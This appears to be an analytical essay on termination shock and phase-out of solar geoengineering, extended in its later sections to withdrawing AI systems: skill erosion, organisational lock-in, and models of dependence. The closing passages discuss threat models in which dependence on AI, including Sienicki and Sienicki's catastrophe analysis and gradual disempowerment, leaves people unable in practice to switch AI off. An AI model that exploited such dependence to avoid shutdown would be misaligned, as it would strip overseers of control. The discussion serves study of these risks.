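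Most of these disagreements stem from different views on whether several actors would have the means to resume SAI, and whether at least one could still use them in a crisis. If both are true, attacks, local disasters or one government's change of mind would rarely cause a termination shock. Otherwise, the buffer period would only delay the warming.

Horton and colleagues examined who could cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050 without substantial help, and found about ten states with the industry to develop the necessary aircraft: the United States, France, Germany, the UK, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Six of them already have access to airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, which the fleet would need. Companies are unlikely to act independently, because aerospace manufacturers rely heavily on their governments as customers.

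But a country that still had to develop a fleet could not take over within a buffer period of months. Suitable aircraft do not exist today. Smith (2024) estimates that it would take roughly two decades to go from a funded decision to begin SAI to its cooling target, because engineers would have to design and certify a new type of aircraft and then build hundreds. A country that started later could save time by copying a proven design, but hardly enough to build a fleet in a few months. Only countries that already had aircraft, crews and supplies could therefore serve as backups.

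Political power further limits which countries could keep SAI going. Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China could carry out SAI against strong opposition, and that either could prevent most other countries from doing so. They were studying how SAI might start, and resuming it could be politically easier because countries that had resisted the first flights might welcome anyone who could prevent sudden warming. Still, if the United States and China both wanted SAI to end, Brazil or France probably could not keep it going.

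The number of independent fleets matters more than the number of technically advanced countries. Two fleets, one American and one Chinese, would give good protection against an earthquake, a terrorist attack or a hostile government in either country. They would give much less protection in a war between the two countries, when each might attack the other's airfields. Indian and Brazilian fleets would help if those countries stayed out of the war and could make their own spare parts.

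Parker and Irvine make a strong case against the idea that any serious accident would set off a termination shock. Their case is weaker when they infer how likely a shock is from how easily states could build a resilient system. They acknowledge that states might not build one, and that fewer countries could help if it were more expensive or technically difficult. Nobody can say whether a future programme would have the protection they describe until somebody buys the backup aircraft and decides who controls them.

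### Safer from shock, harder for its victims to stop

When several countries can deploy SAI, none of them can end it alone, because if one grounded its aircraft, the others could make up the missing cooling. Parker and Irvine regard this as one of their main findings. They call it a "double-edged sword" because it prevents a sudden stop but also leaves anyone with a good reason to demand one less able to get it.

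Suppose SAI shifts the rains away from a poor country with no aircraft. Its government can ask the states that run the programme to change it, pay compensation or begin a phase-out, but it cannot compel them. Each additional backup fleet makes the country's position worse by adding another government it must persuade. Parker and Irvine accept that a minority of the world's people, and conceivably a majority, could suffer serious harm without being able to end it. Fear of termination shock would add to this lock-in by strengthening the case for carrying on.

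A more powerful victim might not accept that position. If negotiation failed, a state with advanced technology could turn to sabotage or counter-geoengineering, which are the threats backup aircraft are least able to counter. Giving affected countries a say in how much SAI the world uses and where would be fairer and would remove one motive for attacking the system. Parker and Irvine recommend wide agreement before deployment and support for countries that suffer from it. Both depend on cooperation between states, which McKinnon says nobody should take for granted.

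## Stopping slowly, and the pressure to continue

Governments that agreed to end a large SAI programme could release a little less material each year and let the masked warming return gradually, though this would take a long time. The popular claim that SAI can never stop once it has started is therefore physically wrong. Parker and Irvine reject it outright, and MacMartin, Caldeira and Keith point out in *Solar Geoengineering to Limit the Rate of Temperature Change* that a decision to end SAI does not automatically mean rapid warming.

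### The arithmetic of a phase-out

Parker and Irvine calculate the length of a phase-out from the rate of warming people are willing to accept. At their benchmark of 0.2 °C per decade, 1 °C of masked warming takes 50 years to return. A rate of 0.5 °C per decade would shorten the phase-out to 20 years, but scientists generally consider that pace dangerous.

The 50-year figure assumes that greenhouse gases have stopped adding warming of their own. If they are still adding 0.1 °C per decade, they use up half of the allowance, and the phase-out has to fit into the other half:

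years needed = 10 × masked warming ÷ (0.2 − greenhouse warming per decade)

| Masked warming | No further greenhouse warming | Greenhouse gases add 0.1 °C per decade | Greenhouse gases add 0.2 °C per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 25 years | 50 years | no end |
| 1 °C | 50 years | 100 years | no end |
| 3 °C | 150 years | 300 years | no end |

In the last column, the programme can stay the same size but never shrink. The planet is currently warming by about 0.25 °C per decade, which is already over the limit. If a government phased out 1 °C of masking over 50 years at that background rate, the planet would warm by 0.45 °C per decade, or 2.25 °C in total.

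The two-layer model supports the basic rule. If a programme builds up to 1 °C of masking over 50 years and then shrinks evenly to nothing over another 50, the phase-out causes very little warming in its first decade and about 0.2 °C in each of the next four. Roughly 0.2 °C of the masked warming is still to come when the phase-out ends.

Much shorter phase-outs slow the warming surprisingly little. Tanaka and colleagues ended their simulated programmes over five years and class that as a rapid cessation. The start-up Stardust has published its own safety criteria in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements that SRM systems should meet* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026), which requires a system to support a phase-down "over timescales of years to a decade to avoid termination shock". In the two-layer model, a ten-year phase-down from 1 °C of masking still causes about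 0.7 °C of warming in the worst decade, compared with 0.84 °C after an overnight stop. Ten years is enough to keep warming within 0.2 °C per decade only if the programme masks less than about 0.3 °C. Stardust's proposal allows a longer phase-down, but a buyer who planned on a decade for a large programme would badly underestimate the time needed.

### Staying small enough to stop

Another way to preserve the option of stopping is to keep the programme small. Parker and Irvine discuss limiting the cooling to a few tenths of a degree, an idea they credit to a 2013 paper by Kosugi. A programme below this limit could end overnight without a termination shock. They estimate the limit at 0.4 °C, while in the two-layer model it is about 0.24 °C.

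Avoiding a few tenths of a degree of warming is worthwhile. Parker and Irvine cite research finding that the half-degree between 1.5 and 2 °C of warming makes a significant difference to sea level, coral reefs, heatwaves and tropical farming.

If SAI cancelled all new warming at today's rate, it would reach the ceiling in only 10 to 16 years. The temperature would then have to rise again, even though the aircraft that could prevent it would still be available. A slower programme that offset only part of the new warming would take longer to reach the ceiling, but would also provide less cooling in the meantime.

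### Where a slow exit leads

A phase-out slows the return of the masked warming but does not reduce the amount that returns. In the earlier illustration, SAI held the world at 2.0 °C for forty years while greenhouse gases built up 1.0 °C of masked warming. Suppose greenhouse warming stops increasing in year 40 and a 50-year phase-out begins. By year 90 the world is at about 3.0 °C, the same temperature it would have reached much sooner after an overnight stop. The extra time lets farmers change crops, cities prepare for heat and some species move.

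After a sudden stop, the climate would return within one to two decades to close to the state it would have been in without SAI, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025). After a long programme, temperatures would go well past where they were before deployment. McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in*, is less accurate in writing that they would probably rise quickly to "pre-deployment levels".

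Restoring the prior temperature without SAI requires removing carbon, as does any plan to make SAI temporary without accepting the full warming when it ends.

### Peak-shaving

The best-known plan of this kind is peak-shaving. Greenhouse gases push the underlying temperature above some limit, such as 1.5 °C, and SAI holds the actual temperature at that limit while people cut emissions to zero and then remove carbon. Once the underlying temperature has fallen back to the limit, no masked warming is left, so the flights can stop without causing warming.

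Keith and MacMartin (2015), in *A Temporary, Moderate and Responsive Scenario for Solar Geoengineering*, proposed a cautious variant of this plan. Their programme offsets only half of the growth in human-caused forcing, adjusts to new evidence, and ends at zero. They argue that many of the alarming features people attribute to SAI, including that it must continue forever, come from the scenarios modellers tend to choose.

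Hornigold and Allen (2021), in *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies*, worked out how long peak-shaving would take. Warming is roughly proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so the rate of warming follows yearly emissions. Suppose the planet is warming at a rate R when it crosses the limit. Emissions then fall in a straight line to zero, and carbon removal grows at the same pace afterwards. The temperature rises ever more slowly, peaks when emissions reach zero, and comes down as a mirror image of the way up. If the whole overshoot lasts D years, the rise takes D/2 years at an average rate of R/2. The height of the peak, T, is therefore

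T = R × D / 4, which gives D = 4 × T / R

At 0.25 °C per decade, lowering a peak of 2 °C to 1.5 °C takes 80 years. A peak twice as high takes twice as long, so the programmes that would cause the worst termination shock also have to run the longest. The masked warming is greatest when the world reaches net-zero emissions, only halfway through the programme.

Eighty years is probably too short, because carbon removal is unlikely to grow as fast as emissions fall. Hornigold and Allen checked their method against a full climate model, using a scenario in which emissions stayed very high until 2040 and then fell about as fast as in any published scenario. Carbon removal eventually reached 18.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and SAI was used to lower peak warming from 3 to 2 °C. The approximate method predicted that SAI would be needed for about 140 years, 40 while the underlying temperature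 rose and 100 while it fell. In the full model, it was needed for 130 years.

They also ran 5,000 variations in a simpler model, where suppressing more than half a degree of warming generally required a commitment of around a century. If carbon removal never reaches tens of billions of tonnes a year, the commitment lasts several centuries. Waxman and colleagues put the current capacity of machines and other novel removal methods at about 100,000 tonnes a year, against emissions of around 40 billion.

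Nobody could therefore promise an end date when flights begin. The Royal Society also says the necessary duration would be unknown at the start and could be many decades or even centuries, depending on future emissions cuts and how the climate responds.

### Masked warming as a debt

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, build an economic model of this dependence on future decisions. A put option is a contract that limits its owner's losses if a price falls, and SAI similarly limits the losses from a warming climate. In return, the world builds up masked warming, which they call "ecological debt". If SAI ends before people have removed enough carbon, the masked warming returns all at once.

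The model calculates the temperature without SAI from the concentration of carbon dioxide, S, in parts per million (ppm):

T = 2.3 × log2(S / 280)

The pre-industrial concentration was 280 ppm, and the logarithm counts how often it has doubled. Each doubling adds 2.3 °C. The model's present-day value of 427 ppm gives 1.4 °C. SAI starts when the temperature reaches 2 °C, at about 512 ppm, and holds it there, so the debt is whatever the formula gives above 2 °C. A termination also destroys part of the economy's productivity for good:

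| Carbon dioxide | Temperature without SAI | Debt | Permanent loss if SAI ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 ppm | 2.0 °C | none | none |
| 600 ppm | 2.5 °C | 0.5 °C | 1% |
| 700 ppm | 3.0 °C | 1.0 °C | 5% |
| 800 ppm | 3.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 12.5% |

Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5% chance of termination in each year that SAI operates. At that rate, the chance of at least one termination in a century is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. It is 33% over the 80 years of Hornigold and Allen's simplest example and 48% over the 130 years in the full climate model. These figures depend entirely on the 0.5%, which nobody can check against experience. The model also rules out any restart, whereas Parker and Irvine expect that somebody would usually resume flights within months.

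### Moral hazard

People sometimes take less care when something protects them from the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. SAI might weaken the effort to cut emissions in this way. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, this happens through the carbon price, which governments set equal to the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If SAI hides the warming from that tonne, the harm looks smaller and the price falls.

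At 600 ppm, the carbon price is $121 a tonne in a world without SAI and $33 in a world where SAI can never fail. The risk of termination pushes the price back up, because each extra tonne adds to the warming that would return if SAI stopped. Above 665 ppm, the price is higher than it would be without SAI. So the incentive to cut emissions recovers, but only after SAI is already masking a lot of warming.

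In the model, the prospect of SAI lowers today's optimal carbon price by 3.4% and raises the value of fossil-fuel companies by 6.5%. When SAI begins, the optimal carbon price is 45% lower than in a world without it.

The human ecologist Malm (2022), in *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion without using a model. He thinks peak-shaving would more likely encourage business as usual than accompany deep emissions cuts. The plan needs governments to act rationally for a century, and he points out that rational governments would already have cut emissions and would not need SAI. He concedes that fossil-fuel companies have so far shown little interest in promoting SAI.

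His point about governments is a good reason to distrust any plan that relies on perfect discipline. It doesn't show that SAI would create moral hazard by making governments behave worse than they otherwise would. Hartzmark and Shue show how that could happen, but they assume that governments follow the carbon price recommended in their model. Neither work measures how real voters or ministers would respond.

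### Why a removal breakthrough may not be enough

Clean energy can stop the underlying warming from growing, but only removing carbon dioxide from the air can reverse it. By Hartzmark and Shue's formula, reducing that warming from 3.0 to 2.0 °C requires lowering the carbon dioxide concentration from about 692 to 512 ppm. At their conversion rate of 7.81 billion tonnes per ppm, that means removing 1,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

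At $100 a tonne, removing enough carbon to get back to 2.0 °C would cost $140 trillion. Running SAI for a century would cost $1 to $2 trillion, at the $10 to $20 billion a year that Parker and Irvine cite. The comparison is a little unfair, since a world that had never used SAI would have to pay the same $140 trillion. But it explains the view, which they attribute to Kruger, that nobody should deploy SAI without large-scale carbon removal as an exit plan, and that the price of SAI should include the cost of that plan.

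Hartzmark and Shue are generous about removal. When their breakthrough arrives, it can remove 15 billion tonnes a year immediately and at no cost. They then calculate the chance of a "safe landing", in which the world gets back to 512 ppm, with emissions no higher than removal, before SAI fails. Starting from 650 ppm, the chances are:

- 47% if there has been no breakthrough yet
- 54% if cheap removal is available
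- 64% if cheap removal and a cheap new source of clean energy, such as fusion, are both available

Stopping slowly is difficult partly because it takes so long. Even with no emissions, carbon removal at full capacity would take 72 years to lower CO2 from 650 to 512 ppm. If the risk of termination is 0.5% a year, SAI has only a 70% chance of lasting that long.

Removal also shrinks the debt, which lowers the carbon price and makes fossil fuels profitable again. If removal is available without the new energy source, emissions rise until they match it, and the concentration then stays near 644 ppm with SAI still running.

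The falling price weakens the incentive to invent the technology, because the inventor earns the carbon price on every tonne. This reward stays below its level in a world without SAI until the concentration reaches 706 ppm. However, the expected wait for the breakthrough, measured from today, lengthens only slightly, from 49 to 50 years.

### Why the model still favours SAI

Despite all this, Hartzmark and Shue find that having SAI available makes people better off in most of their calculations. Seen from today, the gain is a modest 0.015% of consumption, or roughly $15 billion a year in a $100 trillion economy, because SAI lies well in the future and a breakthrough often makes it unnecessary. If the world reaches 2 °C without a breakthrough, the gain is 0.19%. The gain stays positive when they double the losses from termination, increase the damage from climate change or let the termination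 risk grow with the size of the programme.

The result reverses if programmes tend to last only about 25 years and termination does serious damage even when the debt is moderate. It also reverses if the world gets above 831 ppm without a breakthrough.

Some of their assumptions count against SAI. In the model, nobody restarts a failed programme, governments do not get better at protecting it as the stakes rise, and the productivity loss lasts forever. They are also optimistic about emissions cuts and carbon removal, which lowers the gain from SAI because the world needs less cooling. If governments charge only half the full carbon price, the gain seen from today rises from 0.015% to 0.038% of consumption. With a third less removal capacity, it rises to 0.019%. But the model leaves out any harm that SAI does while it is running, which Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge makes SAI look better than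 it should.

Two further modelling choices matter for people who might want to end a programme. The model adds up the welfare of a single average household, so it can't represent a country that loses its rains while the rest of the world gains. It also discounts future welfare by 2% a year, so a loss a century from now counts about 14% as much as the same loss today.

In this model, SAI can have a net benefit even when the world has no way to clear the debt. If neither breakthrough ever arrives, the gain from SAI is much larger, at 0.22% of consumption, because the world relies on the cooling for longer. In *Cooling the planet on credit*, a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Hartzmark and Shue say that SAI could be a bridge to new technology or become "a dangerous dependency".

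### How each year makes stopping harder

McKinnon describes a society as locked in when it keeps a technology because abandoning it would cost too much, not because of its benefits. The physics of SAI alone could cause lock-in. While SAI cancels warming of 0.25 °C per decade, each year of flights adds 0.025 °C to the masked warming, which adds 15 months to the eventual phase-out at Parker and Irvine's rate. Delaying the start of the phase-out by ten years therefore lengthens it by more than twelve years.

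The damage from a sudden stop may grow faster than the debt. Hartzmark and Shue assume that doubling a small debt multiplies the permanent loss by nearly six. But in the second half of a successful peak-shaving programme, carbon removal shrinks the debt, so stopping becomes easier each year.

Habits and institutions add to the pressure. McKinnon lists four ways in which this could start with research, long before anyone deploys SAI:

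- Money already spent on one research programme makes it harder for a better alternative to get started.
- Researchers keep improving the method they are already using, so rivals fall further behind.
- People get used to what exists, and those born under SAI may see it as normal.
- Countries speed up their own research when others do, as in the nuclear arms race.

These are possibilities rather than predictions, and McKinnon says that whether they are already happening is an empirical question. Many research programmes end without leading to anything. Her argument is strongest for the late stages of research, because SAI can only be fully tested by using it on the whole planet.

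In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies well to SAI. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows its effects. By the time they are clear, people have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. The Royal Society warns that confidently detecting a small SAI programme's effect on surface temperatures might take decades, because natural variability is so large, especially in individual regions. By then the programme could have grown well beyond the size at which a sudden stop is safe.

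### What later generations inherit

Parker and Irvine credit Burns and Ott with arguing that fear of termination shock could keep humanity using SAI even after people discover that it does damage. Those people might well belong to a later generation. Somebody born in year 40 of the earlier illustration can continue the programme, phase it out over about fifty years or accept a termination shock. They can't undo the decision to start it, and returning to the climate of year 0 would require a century of carbon removal on a scale that does not exist today.

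McKinnon argues that later generations could have a legitimate complaint even if everything went well. She imagines that SAI begins in 2060, gives the world time to cut emissions, and ends in an orderly phase-out that starts in 2160. By 2300, the temperature is stable and nobody has suffered a termination shock. The people of 2300 can still object that their ancestors knowingly exposed them to the risk of one without providing a way to stop. She compares this with drunk driving, which is wrong even when the driver gets home without hurting anyone.

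One objection is that refusing SAI would also endanger later generations, by exposing them to warming it could have masked. The analogy is weaker if there was no sober way home. McKinnon anticipates this and argues more narrowly that even if SAI research is a sensible precaution, it is a better one with a working means of shutting it down. She wants independent oversight that looks for signs of lock-in, and the power to withdraw funding or ethical approval, or to ban large field experiments by treaty, but she does not ask for a moratorium. Her argument is persuasive, because shutting down a research programme does very little harm compared with ending a mature SAI programme.

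### Can small steps keep the choice open?

Supporters of a gradual approach think the dilemma is manageable. Parker and Irvine recommend increasing SAI slowly, with extensive monitoring before and after it starts. Scientists could then study the effects of worldwide deployment while it was still safe to turn the system off.

Waxman and colleagues describe how the early steps might work. A first pilot would exert negligible forcing and test whether the particles spread as planned. A second would exert about 0.3 watts per square metre, enough for satellites to measure the change in the planet's energy balance directly. In the two-layer model, a forcing of that size cools the planet by only about 0.15 °C in ten years, so stopping overnight would cause no termination shock.

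Researchers could quickly learn about particles, ozone and reflected sunlight from such pilots, but much less about rainfall. Waxman and colleagues cite analyses in which natural swings in regional climate hide the effect of SAI for years to decades. Pilots also could not show effects that appear only at greater strength. Small steps therefore help most with problems that show up early, and going beyond the ceiling would still mean risking the others.

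The ceiling also has to hold under political pressure, and Hartzmark and Shue assume that it would not. They expect that if a programme let temperatures rise beyond what a country suffering deadly heat could tolerate, that country would use its own aircraft to supply the missing cooling. They may overestimate how easily such a country could act, since few states could build a fleet and the United States or China could stop most of the others. But the people pressing for more cooling would have an urgent reason to want it, while keeping the programme small would mainly benefit those who might one day need to end it.

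## Why withdrawing an AI system may not restore what came before

While an SAI programme runs well, the warming it masks grows without anyone feeling it. Similarly, people who rely on a machine can lose skills and may not notice until the machine stops. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem decades before modern AI, in industrial plants and aircraft where a computer did the routine work and a human operator stood by to take over if something went wrong.

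An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner again. Operators also usually have to take manual control when something has gone wrong with the plant, and the job then requires more skill than usual.

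Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time.

The first people to supervise automated plants had often run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automation relied on these manual skills, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step in. Some operators did not accept the new role, and at one plant managers had to be present at night to stop staff from switching the process back to manual.

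### What else changes while the system works

Lost practice may be a small part of the problem for an organisation. Suppose an insurer employs 100 people who each settle 10 claims a day, for a total of 1,000. It introduces an AI system, lets most of the staff leave over the following years, and uses the savings to win customers. Eventually 20 people and the AI settle 3,000 claims a day.

Suppose the insurer then switches off the AI, and the 20 remaining staff are so out of practice that each can settle only 5 claims a day. Together they can settle 100, which leaves a daily shortfall of 2,900. This shortfall corresponds to the warming that geoengineering masks. Lost skill accounts for 100 of those claims, the departure of 80 staff for 800, and growth in business for 2,000. Even after the 20 regain their old speed, the insurer would need 280 more people who work as fast as they do.

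Rohde (2026) explains in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* how a firm can get into this position without planning to. The AI's output looks like skilled work, so managers conclude that the AI has replaced the skill, and they hire fewer beginners. The experts who remain have nobody to train. When they leave, the firm loses their tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that nobody wrote down, such as why an old system works the way it does.

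Rohde's paper synthesizes other research, mostly on software, and doesn't measure how much capability firms have lost. Part of its case rests on a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers, and the tools have improved greatly since then. But better tools would make the training problem worse, because they would give firms even less reason to hire beginners.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to favor firms that hand more decisions to AI over those that insist on close human oversight. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. The number of experts can then fall before AI is able to replace them.

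Switching off the AI reverses few of these changes by itself:

| What changed | What switching off does | Likely time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lost practice | They start practising again | Weeks to months |
| Experts left | Nothing, until the firm hires or trains others | Years, if experts are scarce |
| Tacit knowledge went with them | Nothing, until people work it out again | Years, or never |
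| Managers rebuilt procedures and workloads around the AI | Nothing, until they redesign the work | Months to years |
| Competitors adopted AI too | Nothing, and they may take the firm's customers | Outside the firm's control |

The last column is a rough judgement because nobody has timed all these recoveries. The figure for lost practice is the best supported. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, cite research suggesting that people lose half of an unused cognitive skill within weeks to months. Relearning the skill could be faster or slower than losing it.

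### Why people might not go back by choice

Even lost practice may not return if people remain free to use AI. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a large group of people who all do the same task, either with AI or without it. Each person has a skill s between 0 (none) and 1 (expert), which changes as follows:

ds/dt = λH · (1 − s) when working without AI

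ds/dt = −λA · s when working with AI

λH is the speed of relearning and λA the speed of forgetting. In the main version they are equal. Working without AI earns a person an amount equal to their skill. Working with AI earns b, the benefit of AI, however skilled the user is.

From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy how that colleague works. Copying is more likely if the colleague earns more, but nobody calculates what they themselves would earn by switching. In the main version, if people reconsider about once a week, a complete beginner reaches 63% of full skill after about five weeks of practice.

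The group ends up in one of two stable states. Either everyone is an expert who works without AI, or everyone uses AI and has lost the skill.

AI spreads among experts only if b is above 1, because a lone AI user earns b while everyone else earns 1. Going back is harder, because someone who gives up AI in a group of AI users starts with no skill and earns almost nothing at first. Colleagues are unlikely to copy them until their skill has grown, and they may go back to AI before then.

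Suppose b is 0.6. Everyone would earn more as an expert, but Lambiotte's formulas imply that a person who gives up AI goes back to it after only about 11 days on average. Their skill averages 0.26 over that time, and they persuade an average of only 0.57 others to join them, so independent work dies out. It spreads only if b is below 0.32, the level at which the average skill of someone who has given up AI matches what AI earns.

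As b rises, the group switches to AI at 1, but as b falls again, the group doesn't switch back until b reaches 0.32. This hysteresis comes from skill erosion, without which the group would switch at 1 in both directions.

Lambiotte also simulated a temporary boost to AI, such as a period of low prices. People chose at random in 2% of their decisions, so a few kept trying the less popular way of working. The benefit of AI, b, started at 0.6, when few people used it, rose to 1.2 for a while, then returned to 0.6. After a boost of 15 weeks, AI use fell back to a low level in all 20 runs. After 16 weeks, it stayed high in 30% of them. After 17 weeks, it stayed high in all of them, and the group remained dependent on AI for the other 400 weeks of the simulation.

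Several things move the thresholds:

| Version of the model | AI spreads if b is above | Independent work returns if b is below |
|---|---|---|
| Skills never erode | 1 | 1 |
| Main version | 1 | 0.32 |
| People relearn twice as fast | 1 | 0.49 |
| 2% of decisions are random | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| AI earns 0.3 less once everyone uses it | 1 | 0.62 |

The last row represents work that loses value when everyone's output looks alike. In the main version, the speed of forgetting does not affect the threshold for return, because someone who has completely lost a skill starts from zero however quickly they lost it. But faster forgetting does trap a group sooner. The boost has to last 37 weeks to make AI use permanent at the slowest rate of forgetting Lambiotte tested, and 11 weeks at the fastest.

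Lambiotte therefore expects that retraining would make a return easier and that tools that keep users mentally engaged would delay the trap. Hysteresis also weakens if skilled people get more out of AI than unskilled people do. In one version of the model, the range of b with two stable states shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05 when AI-assisted work depends partly on the user's skill.

Whether a group returns to working without AI also depends on who still has the skill. Lambiotte started several groups with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some returned to independent work and others ended up using only AI. In these runs, skill did about three times as much to help a return when it belonged to people who still worked without AI. An organisation that tests only its employees' average skill could therefore misjudge whether it has a fallback.

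Frigerio and colleagues independently reached similar results a month earlier. In a simplified version of their model, AI use jumps when its benefit reaches 0.925 and drops back only when the benefit falls to 0.325. They also found that making AI's output more varied can make it harder to return to lower AI use, because AI users then lose less from producing similar work. The two models share most of their assumptions, so their agreement only modestly supports either one.

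Both models describe people who can choose to keep using AI. If AI disappeared permanently, everyone in Lambiotte's model would have to practise and would regain 90% of full skill in about 12 weeks. The hysteresis could keep people from giving up AI voluntarily, but it would not stop them from relearning after a forced shutdown.

### A model in which relearning is much slower

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are more pessimistic because they assume that learning requires some existing skill. Their model follows human capability H and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D, both between 0 and 1:

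dH/dt = α · (H + 0.01) · (1 − H) · (1 − D) − β · H · D

The first part is learning, which happens only on work that people still do themselves. Learning is very slow when H is near zero, and the 0.01 represents the small effect of education on people with no skill. The second part is forgetting. In a separate equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, exceeds H, and the equation also includes social pressure to do as others do.

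In simulations by Park and colleagues, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as K is below 0.80. It falls to 0.59 when K is 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They put the critical level of K at about 0.85, with a range of 0.82 to 0.92 under other assumptions. They take the name "enrichment paradox" from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise populations of predators and their prey.

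To estimate K for real systems, they divide an AI model's scores on professional and academic tests by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. AI would therefore have passed the critical level long ago, although they warn that test scores may overstate competence in real work.

People are least prepared to lose an AI system when it is very reliable. With K at 0.9, human capability settles at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time, because each failure forces people to practise. Bainbridge made a similar point about successful automation.

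Park and colleagues call the dependent state "near-absorbing" and say that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries without AI to recover it. Their equation does imply a slow start, but not necessarily such a long recovery. The table compares the two models if people start with no skill, the AI disappears and everyone works without it. One "learning time" is 1/λH in Lambiotte's model and 1/α in theirs:

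| Learning times since the AI disappeared | Skill regained, Lambiotte | Skill regained, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 16% |
| 5 | 99% | 61% |
| 7 | over 99% | 92% |

With a learning time of five weeks, people would regain most of the skill within about six months, even in the pessimistic model. Recovery takes centuries only if the learning time is many decades. Park and colleagues do estimate a learning time of about 77 years by fitting the model to national mathematics scores from 15 countries. But those scores also reflect changes in curricula, populations and, most recently, the pandemic, so they are weak evidence of how fast people could relearn a skill they urgently needed.

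### What researchers have measured

Researchers have some evidence that people lose skills while relying on AI or other automation, but have not observed the thresholds in these models. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data. Park and colleagues fitted the speed of forgetting in four fields, including medicine and aviation, but used only one observation for each, which guaranteed a good fit. For aviation, they treated the share of pilots who failed a test as the share of skill they had lost. They acknowledge that the evidence supports rates of decay but not a critical threshold. Frigerio and colleagues note that most experiments are short and do not establish lasting loss.

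Some of the assumptions also fit organisations poorly. In Lambiotte's model, people change how they work by copying one another, but an employer can order everyone to work without AI for six weeks. The model also lets an AI user's skill fall to zero, although someone who checks and corrects an AI's work still gets some practice.

Some lost skills may never be needed again. Few people would want to give up calculators to get better at long division. Delegating one task also frees time to improve at another, and Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. Total capability rose slightly above its original level if people spent all the freed time on the second skill, but the gain disappeared once AI was good at both. This measure treats every lost skill as equally serious, although a loss matters much less if another machine or supplier can take over.

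AI can also teach, so its effect on people's skills depends on how they use it as well as how much. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who could get answers from GPT-4 later did worse on their own, while a version that gave hints avoided the decline. Frigerio and colleagues accept that AI designed to support learning could reverse the effect in their model.

### What remains after the system is gone

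People may regain their skills and still work in ways that the AI shaped. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses that term for the effects that persist after an organisation withdraws an AI system, and lists six kinds:

- Capability: staff can no longer make the judgments they left to the AI.
- Procedures: checklists and approval rules still follow the AI's categories.
- Data: the AI's scores remain in the records, where people treat them as facts.
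- Accountability: nobody has settled who was responsible for its mistakes.
- Legitimacy: the public no longer trusts the organisation.
- Equity: people whom the AI treated unfairly still live with the consequences.

Bad data left behind by a withdrawn AI system is easy to miss. If the system wrongly marked a customer as a fraud risk, an employee may rely on that mark years later without knowing where it came from. A new AI system trained on the same records could learn the old one's mistakes.

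Frimpong gives two cases, the second better documented than the first. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down some women's applications. Frimpong concedes that nobody has documented how the tool affected later hiring, so any lasting influence is an inference. In the Netherlands, an official inquiry found that the tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud. Until 2019, the authority had used an algorithm to select claims for checks. In 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

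The Dutch families' losses came from the system's use, and keeping it would only have added to them. Lost skills and rebuilt procedures, by contrast, can make withdrawal itself harmful, which gives an organisation a reason to keep a system it would otherwise reject.

### When the power to stop becomes too costly to use

The insurer in the earlier example can still switch off its AI at any time. Suppose it discovers that the system wrongly rejects 1% of claims, or 30 a day. Switching it off would leave 2,900 claims a day unsettled, so the managers will probably keep it running while they look for a fix. Early on, when the AI handled perhaps 100 claims a day, they could have switched it off over the same fault with little disruption. As the insurer depends more on the AI, a fault has to be worse to justify switching it off.

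Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine this problem in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a wider analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe. The common reply that people can always switch off a computer assumes that they will notice the danger in time, can reach the machines responsible and will not create a greater hazard by stopping them. If hospitals, banks or power grids depend on an AI system, an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop it but no workable way to do without it.

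Sienicki and Sienicki say an organisation can avoid this outcome by keeping a tested fallback. Their analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how often dependence would prevent a shutdown.

Competition also makes it harder for the insurer to withdraw its AI alone, because customers can move to rivals that still use theirs. If every insurer has to withdraw at once, perhaps because they all rent the same model, they don't lose customers to each other this way, but none has spare staff to help the others. Similarly, few countries would have surplus food to sell if heat reduced harvests nearly everywhere after SAI stopped.

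Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. They say that economies and governments serve people partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, that need weakens. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This makes the change harder for voters to reverse, and people could lose the power to stop using AI even if they keep the legal right to do so.

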